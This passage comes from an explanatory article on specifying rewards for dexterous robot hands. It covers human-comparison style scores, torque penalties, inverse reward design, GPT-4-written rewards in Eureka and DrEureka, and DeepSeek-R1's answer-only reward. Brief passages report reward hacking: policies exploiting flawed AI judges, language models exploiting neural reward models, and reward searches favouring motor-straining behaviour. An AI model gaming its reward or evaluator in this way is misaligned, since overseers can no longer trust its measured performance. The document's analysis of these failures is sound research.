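A single questionable number accounts for about 40% of the fall in the average success rate. For a task with one hand, Ding and colleagues give the original success rate as 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.94. A rate between 0 and 1 can't vary that much, so the figure probably measures something else. Without this task, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48.

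The remaining difference of 0.05 could be due to chance. Each average combines ten training runs per task, and success often varied widely between runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. On the four new tasks, the average fell only from 0.48 to 0.47.

A real fall in success would still be compatible with ties, because a strong style reward can push a policy past the natural motions that cost nothing. Suppose a hand can move in three ways:

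| Motion | Task return | Style score | Total with style weight 10 | Total with style weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural | 100 | 0.8 | **108** | 180 |
| Very natural but clumsy | 90 | 1 | 100 | **190** |

The odd and natural motions earn the same task return, and a weight of 10 is enough to select the natural one. A weight of 100 selects the clumsy motion and lowers the task return. Someone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that natural motion always lowers the task return.

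The weight in Ding and colleagues' experiment may well have been large enough for this to happen. With *α* at 0.2, moving from the lowest possible style score to the highest is worth 40% of the average task reward. When they varied *α* on three tasks, a smaller value usually gave higher success while the reward model's scores stayed fairly high, which fits the idea that the larger weights were too high. A fuller test would lower the weight step by step and ask people to judge the motion each time, to see how natural it still looks once the weight no longer reduces success.

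The answer seems to differ between tasks. On the pen task, people overwhelmingly preferred the tuned policy, and its measured success was also higher. On the object-passing task, the motion became much more natural, and the change in success was well within the variation between runs. Both results are consistent with a task reward that leaves the style of movement open, although the return could still have changed while success stayed the same. For grasping and placing, measured success fell and people liked the motion no better, so a trade-off between style and success doesn't explain the result. The reward model may have scored the wrong movements highly, or the further training may have made a working policy worse.

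The extra term for making policies differ provides more evidence that the dense reward is underspecified, because adding it made the policies' motions more varied without lowering average success. Ding and colleagues say that without the term, policies trained from different random seeds tend to settle on one or a few ways of moving, but the effect they measured was more modest. For passing an object, the average distance between the policies' trajectories rose from 53.0 to 58.7, while success stayed at about 85%. On the other two tasks they measured, the distance rose slightly and average success increased.

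If random seeds alone do produce little variety in hands, similar motions across training runs are no sign that the reward requires them.

### Torque and energy penalties on the same tasks

Ding and colleagues also tested written penalties on four of the tasks. They added penalties for torque and energy use to the task reward, following earlier work by Qi, and trained five policies on each task. The table compares average success rates:

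| Task | Original reward | With human comparisons | With torque and energy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw and catch | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pass an object between hands | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Take the cap off a pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The penalties made the hands stiffer. On the bottle task, the twisting hand kept its fingers almost straight, so it never got the cap off. Keeping the fingers straight and still takes little effort, but twisting off a cap requires them to bend and push.

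The comparison isn't entirely fair to written penalties. The policies tuned with human comparisons had already learned the tasks before the style score was added. Ding and colleagues describe training for 20,000 episodes with the penalties and don't mention raising the penalties gradually. Experience with RotateIt and *ViserDex* suggests that a gradual increase might have prevented the failure on the bottle task. Ding and colleagues scaled the penalties to each task's reward but report results for only one setting.

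Timing is less likely to explain how the hands looked. On throwing and passing, policies trained with penalties succeeded about as often as those tuned with human comparisons, but the hands still twisted their fingers or stretched them oddly. An effort penalty will favour an odd posture if that posture takes less effort than a natural one.

This also casts doubt on Ding and colleagues' assumption that human-like motion uses less energy and protects the joints better. They didn't measure either benefit. If human-like motion took the least effort, the torque and energy penalties should have moved the hands towards it.

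Penalties and human comparisons suit different preferences. Force and motor heat don't show on video, so a designer who cares about them needs to measure and penalise them. Human comparisons are more useful for how a motion looks, which has no obvious formula, but people can only choose among motions that training has already produced. In a cup-swinging task, none of the varied policies moved in a human-like way, even with a carefully chosen starting grip and an elaborate reward, so people had no natural motion to choose. Ding and colleagues doubt that further rounds would have helped.

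### More recent ways of stating preferences

Outside dexterous hands, *Assistax* (2025) uses written preferences about physical contact in simulated tasks where a robot assists a person. The designer specifies a preferred range of force, a preferred range of speed and a penalty for each new contact after the first. This penalty discourages poking, which matters for a task like scratching someone's skin.

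Each preference has a weight for how much the simulated person cares about it. The policy's observations include the preferences, so in principle the same policy can treat someone who likes a light touch differently from someone who prefers a firm touch. Ding and colleagues' reward model instead combines five people's opinions into a single score.

The preferences in *Assistax* account for between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward per step. With weights this large, the robot may give up some task performance to satisfy the preferences. That may be right for a robot that touches people, since scratching someone's itch quickly isn't a success if it hurts them.

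*OHP-RL* (2026) takes its preferences from human interventions during robot manipulation. When a person steps in, the intervention indicates that they prefer their own action to the robot's at that moment. This is more precise than a comparison of two whole videos, which doesn't show which moment made the difference. The method uses these preferences to guide changes to the policy directly. Two earlier methods also learn from interventions. One makes no explicit use of the task reward, and the other adds the human judgements to its estimates of future reward.

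*OHP-RL* describes reconciling human preferences with the task reward as a key challenge. Ding and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they chose *α*. Intervening to correct a robot hand also requires more skill than judging a video, because the person must produce a better motion through the controls and not just recognise one.

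## Tasks that no human can demonstrate

Demonstrations, interventions and comparisons of videos all depend on someone who knows what good motion looks like, and for some tasks nobody knows. If the reward also doesn't specify how the robot should move, training will still produce some motion, but the success rate won't show whether that motion is good.

### Why a demonstrator may be missing

A robot may have a body so unlike ours that no person can demonstrate its task. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) trained a four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, which no person could demonstrate on four legs. EPFL's detachable, two-sided robot hand raises the same problem.

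Even when a robot's hand is shaped like ours, a task can also require more speed, strength or precision than people have. In milder cases, people can do the task themselves but can't steer a robot through it, as with the pen in the 2017 experiment.

Sometimes people can check only the outcome. A hand might tighten a screw deep inside a machine, where no camera can see its fingers.

| Situation | What is missing | What the designer can still check |
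|---|---|---|
| Body unlike ours | a familiar posture to compare with | force, heat, energy and smoothness |
| Task beyond human ability | knowledge of how much force or speed the task needs | the same measurements, but with no human benchmark |
| Only the outcome is visible | any view of the motion | the result, and whatever sensors are inside the robot |

The hand experiments suggest that in these tasks, idle joints will settle wherever training happens to leave them, and the robot will rush if the reward favours an early finish. But people are less likely to notice. Rajeswaran and colleagues could spot an odd hammer grip because they knew how people hold hammers, whereas few people would know whether a leg position on a yoga ball was odd.

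Published scores are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 98 state a success criterion, but no two state the same one. One of these methods ends an attempt when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal. Some papers measure how far the fingers sink into the object in a planned grasp, but none measures this in the motion the trained policy carries out.

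Designers also leave out behavior they don't expect. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot jumping onto a table, which a person may never mention because they wrongly think it's impossible. Such mistakes are probably more common when the robot's body is unfamiliar, because the designer knows less about what it can do.

### Measuring how far policies differ

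A designer can look for gaps in the reward without knowing what good motion looks like, by taking policies with nearly the same return and measuring how much they differ in quantities the reward omits, such as motor heat or peak force. This works even if every policy looks equally strange.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test for predictive models, which could be adapted to a hand:

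| Test | What it does | Example for a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | reports results separately for each group | peak force on light and on heavy objects |
| Shifted | changes the test conditions in a specific way | less friction than in training |
| Contrastive | changes one input and checks the response | a ball of another colour, which shouldn't affect the grip |

The chance of finding a policy that overheats a motor depends on how many policies are trained. If one training run in ten produces such a policy, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of including at least one, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. If different random seeds tend to produce similar motions, as Ding and colleagues reported, even 29 runs may not be enough. The direct search for a low-wear policy, described earlier, doesn't rely on chance in this way.

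For each task in *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues trained policies with the same reward but 16 different ranges of simulated physics, then tested them all on the real robot. They couldn't rank the policies in simulation because each had been trained under different conditions.

The four-legged robot was supposed to run at 2 metres per second. It averaged 1.66 across the 16 settings and 1.83 with the best one. Results varied much more for a four-fingered LEAP hand, which had to keep turning a cube for 20 seconds. It turned the cube by 4.67 radians on average and by 9.39 with the best setting, and some policies dropped the cube.

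Besides task performance, Ma and colleagues recorded the torque at the running robot's hips. When they varied the physics during training as widely as the initial policy could tolerate, the robot exerted too much torque and ran at only 1.43 metres per second. The reward had no term for torque, so torque depended partly on the training conditions, although the test doesn't show how much torque would vary among policies with equal returns.

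After an audit finds a spread of policies, someone still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues, who train image classifiers to disagree, save effort by asking people to label only the images that cause the most disagreement. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers could be using the same feature, so the method instead makes their answers nearly independent. A hand designer would similarly want policies that use different grips, not just mirror images of one grip.

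An audit covers only the quantities the designer lists. If nobody thinks to measure how hard the fingers rub against each other, the policies could differ greatly in this without anyone finding out.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An audit can reveal a gap in the reward, but it doesn't determine how the robot should act there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and act cautiously where that evidence is lacking.

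In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

Alice had tested the reward only where there was no lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a model of how designers choose rewards:

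*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × expected true return in training)

The expected true return is how much true reward Alice would get, on average, from a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot can use this model to calculate how probable each possible true reward is, given the one she wrote.

It then has to act on these probabilities. Suppose each step costs 1, and the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava. A detour takes eight steps. The robot considers three equally likely values for the lava:

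| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | +5 | −8 |
| **Average** | **−5** | **−8** |
| **Worst case** | **−15** | **−8** |

A robot that maximises the average return still drives through the lava, just as it would with no uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route whose worst possible return is highest, which is the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little, which also favours the detour here.

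They tested the method in small grid worlds. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, and the cautious ones mostly avoided it. Caution worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robots faced a harder inference, because they had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

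### What a cautious hand would do

The method should help a robot hand deal with factors that never varied in training. For example, if the simulator doesn't model motor heat, the written reward is no evidence about whether the designer minds hot motors, so a cautious control policy would try to keep them cool.

Finger posture is different because it varies in training. One approximation used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treats the written reward as a set of imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. If the reward doesn't depend on the ring finger, ten such demonstrations might show it curled five times and straight five times. That even split is about 75 times more likely if the designer is indifferent than if they prefer a curled finger strongly enough to produce one 88% of the time. The method would therefore indicate that the designer probably doesn't care.

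That conclusion is reasonable if the designer watched the hand during training and was satisfied with its motion, but not if they looked only at the success rate. Inverse reward design is therefore better suited to unexpected behavior that appears after training than to odd motions already present during training.

Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Nearly every movement warms a motor, so a hand that is very cautious about heat might not move at all.

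The outcome depends partly on what the robot compares each option with. If it compares options with its starting state, it tends to stay put when unsure. Comparing them with typical behaviour in training worked best in the grid worlds, where the test maps were similar to the training map.

The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it must solve a planning problem during inference. That is manageable for a robot that moves in four directions on a grid, but much harder for a hand with 24 joints. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the possible true rewards don't have to come from the same set as the rewards the designer could write. The inference could therefore include a penalty for wear even if the designer could not have written one.

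More evidence from the designer would reduce the need for caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) present a method that takes a separate reward the designer has written for each environment and infers one reward that fits them all. They tested it with people in grid worlds and on motion planning for a robot with seven joints. Someone designing rewards for a robot hand could write one for eggs and another for hammers, without finding weights that suit both.

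Mechergui and Sreedharan object that there may be no single true reward to infer. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor mistakes each for the other. Any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch will look wrong to the supervisor. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the robot should instead infer which states the person expects it to reach or avoid. For a hand, one such expectation would be "never let a motor exceed 80°C", which remains useful even if the designer is mistaken about which grips heat the motors.

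### Rewards from a language model

A language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, so the rewards it writes may reflect preferences that a designer forgot to state. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated tasks. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's code without its reward. It wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy with each. The system then gave GPT-4 the most successful reward, along with statistics from its training, and prompted it to improve the reward. A full search had five such rounds.

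The resulting rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks. They also helped a simulated Shadow Hand learn to spin a pen continuously. The hand first practised turning the pen to random positions, and policies without this practice couldn't complete even one cycle.

In a separate task, turning an object to a target orientation with the Shadow Hand, one GPT-4 reward had a correlation of −0.26 with the human-written reward. The policy trained on the GPT-4 reward still improved on the sparse-reward result by 45% more than the policy trained on the human-written reward did, which gave it a normalised score of 1.45.

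Ma and colleagues see such cases as evidence that their method can discover principles that run counter to human intuition. The published code suggests a less flattering explanation for at least part of the difference. It multiplies a score for the object's rotation by a score for the fingertips' distance from the object's centre, then subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is at least 10 cm away. But the distance score also treats those distant fingertips as if they were touching the centre. With a rotation score of 1, the rewards are:

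| Position of the fingertips | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| All five 5 cm from the centre | 0.61 |
| Four at 5 cm, one more than 10 cm away | 0.19 |
| All five more than 10 cm away | 0.50 |

The reward discourages one stray finger but hardly distinguishes a hand that surrounds the object from one with all its fingertips far away, and it's hard to see why anyone would want that.

The rotation score has a similar quirk. The simulator describes each orientation with four numbers, and reversing all their signs gives the same orientation. A perfect match scores 1 with one set of signs and 1.65 with the other. An object half a turn from its target also scores 1. The highest score still goes to a correct match, which may be why the policy succeeded. No reward term depends on force, wear or joint angles.

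A high success score therefore didn't show that the reward was sensible, let alone that it contained the missing preferences. The search may even remove such preferences. *DrEureka*, a later paper by Ma and colleagues, points out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that keeps the most successful reward will tend to drop penalties that prevent this.

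People can describe the preferences in words. In another *Eureka* experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Most of the 20 people who compared the two gaits preferred the new one, although it was slightly slower. Ma and colleagues considered it safer and more stable. The person giving feedback had to know what good running looks like but didn't have to demonstrate it.

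### Safety instructions

For *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues added safety instructions to the task description. They told GPT-4 that the four-legged robot should keep its body level at a height of 34 cm, move its legs smoothly and avoid its joint limits. GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies five scores:

*r* = speed × height × levelness × joint limits × smoothness

Multiplying the scores prevents the robot from making up for a serious fault by running faster, because the whole reward for a step is zero if any joint passes its limit. If the scores were added, the robot could accept a fixed penalty whenever extra speed earned more than the penalty took away. Multiplication is one way to deal with the preference for haste in the relocation task, where a small wear penalty made little difference.

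The instructions had a large effect on the real robot. Without varied physics in training, the policy from the original *Eureka* method didn't move forward, while the policy with the safety-based reward ran at 1.21 metres per second. Adding varied physics raised this to an average of 1.66, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed reward and set of physics ranges. Ma and colleagues describe the gait as natural, but didn't ask other people to rate it.

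For the cube, the instructions called for smooth, steady motion and a penalty for moving the fingers far from their starting positions. The final reward includes the finger penalty and discourages cube sliding, but it has no term for smooth finger movement. The instructions suggested turning the cube at about 0.25 radians per second, while allowing faster rotation. The reward gives 0.25 for that speed and about 0.78 for 1 radian per second, so it strongly favors faster rotation.

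The best policy turned the real cube 2.9 times as far as the human-designed one. That result alone wouldn't show a designer that the reward left out one of the requests. A few minutes spent reading the reward code would reveal the omission, which is an advantage over a reward model whose criteria are hidden in a neural network.

Balancing on a yoga ball is the best test of a task that no human can demonstrate, because it also had no earlier reward. GPT-4's instructions were to penalise fast or jittery actions that could burn out the motors. The final reward penalises sudden changes and large commands, and favours keeping the feet near the top of the ball. The real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, with some support from a strap, and for more than four minutes in an outdoor run.

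Here too, people supplied the preferences. GPT-4 turned them into formulas and chose the weights, but someone had to know that jittery motion burns out motors. Ma and colleagues report how long the robot balanced but not how hot its motors got.

### Generated videos and AI judges

An AI model can also supply a demonstration that nobody performed. *DexMan*'s higher success rate with videos generated by Google's Veo 3 is encouraging, though the tasks may have differed in difficulty. *DexMan* needs only one video, without depth or camera information. It reconstructs the object from the first frame, estimates the object's size by comparing it with the person's hand, and places it in the simulator so that it won't fall over.

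The hand in the video is still a human hand. A video model trained mainly on footage of people can show how a person might hold an unusual object, but it has no comparable footage to draw on for a six-fingered hand. The videos it generates can also violate physics. Hsieh and colleagues define success as reproducing the object's motion in the video, so an impossible motion causes a visible failure, but a grip that would overload a motor does not.

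AI models can also judge motion. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how human a grasp looked, but only after training. Using the ratings as a reward would be riskier, because the policy could learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models learned to exploit neural reward models during long training. The developers used rewards based on general preferences in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

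When Guo and colleagues used an AI model to compare pairs of answers, they asked for each judgement four times with the answers in random order, discarded pairs with only a small difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. A judge of robot videos would need similar checks, such as swapping the order and matching the playing time. These checks reduce bias, but they don't give the judge information about how hard a finger is pressing or what posture suits an unfamiliar body.

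### Reasoning with a reward for the answer alone

A comparison from outside robotics is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that Guo and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not score the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

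The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that the languages mixed because the original model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The reward did not favor sticking to one language, just as the relocation reward did not favor curling an idle finger.

One argument for training a reasoning model without human examples is that copying human reasoning could limit the model to human methods, and that written solutions often omit steps such as checking and reconsidering. The same argument supports letting a robot hand find its own grip.

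For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues started again from the original model and trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, some of these examples came from R1-Zero, and people had filtered and corrected them. Guo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language.

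In a separate test, adding the language reward slightly reduced performance. Mixing languages may therefore have helped a little, which would mean the original reward slightly favoured it. Or the extra term may have made the search harder.

The table shows accuracy at several stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after examples | R1 after reinforcement learning with language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
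| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The model had not yet had any reinforcement learning when it scored low after the examples, so those scores don't show that readable reasoning is much worse. The final model was slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better at programming, but worse on the olympiad and the science questions. Too many other things changed between the two models to attribute these differences to readability. R1 could still reason in English when the question was in a third language, so the problem didn't disappear completely.

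### Where the comparison with hands breaks down

The language reward had an advantage that a small style term for a hand usually lacks. For each question, the training algorithm samples 16 answers and calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers are correct and properly formatted. Eight are entirely in the intended language, and the other eight are 98% in it. Their rewards differ by only 0.02, but the standard deviation is 0.01, so the two groups get advantages of +1 and −1. Because every answer is correct, the whole training signal comes from this small difference in style, yet the advantages are the same as those for eight right and eight wrong answers without the language reward.

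In language tasks, correct answers all earn the same reward, so such ties are common. A robot hand's dense reward changes with every small difference in distance or timing, so two attempts almost never tie. Random variation could therefore hide the small wear penalty in the relocation example, even though an equally small reward could be effective in a language task.

R1-Zero also began with a model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning, whereas a hand trained from scratch begins with nearly random movements. R1-Zero's unreadable passages partly departed from human habits, but a hand has no such habits unless it learns them from demonstrations or broad pretraining.

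People could also correct R1-Zero's reasoning directly. An annotator can translate a sentence or delete a confusing step without changing the answer. Correcting a robot's finger movement is harder, because the change may make the hand drop the object. If no human can do the task, the annotator may not know what to correct.

Unclear reasoning can still lead to an answer that others can check and use, but a robot hand's motion can strain the joints or hurt someone nearby even when the result is perfect.
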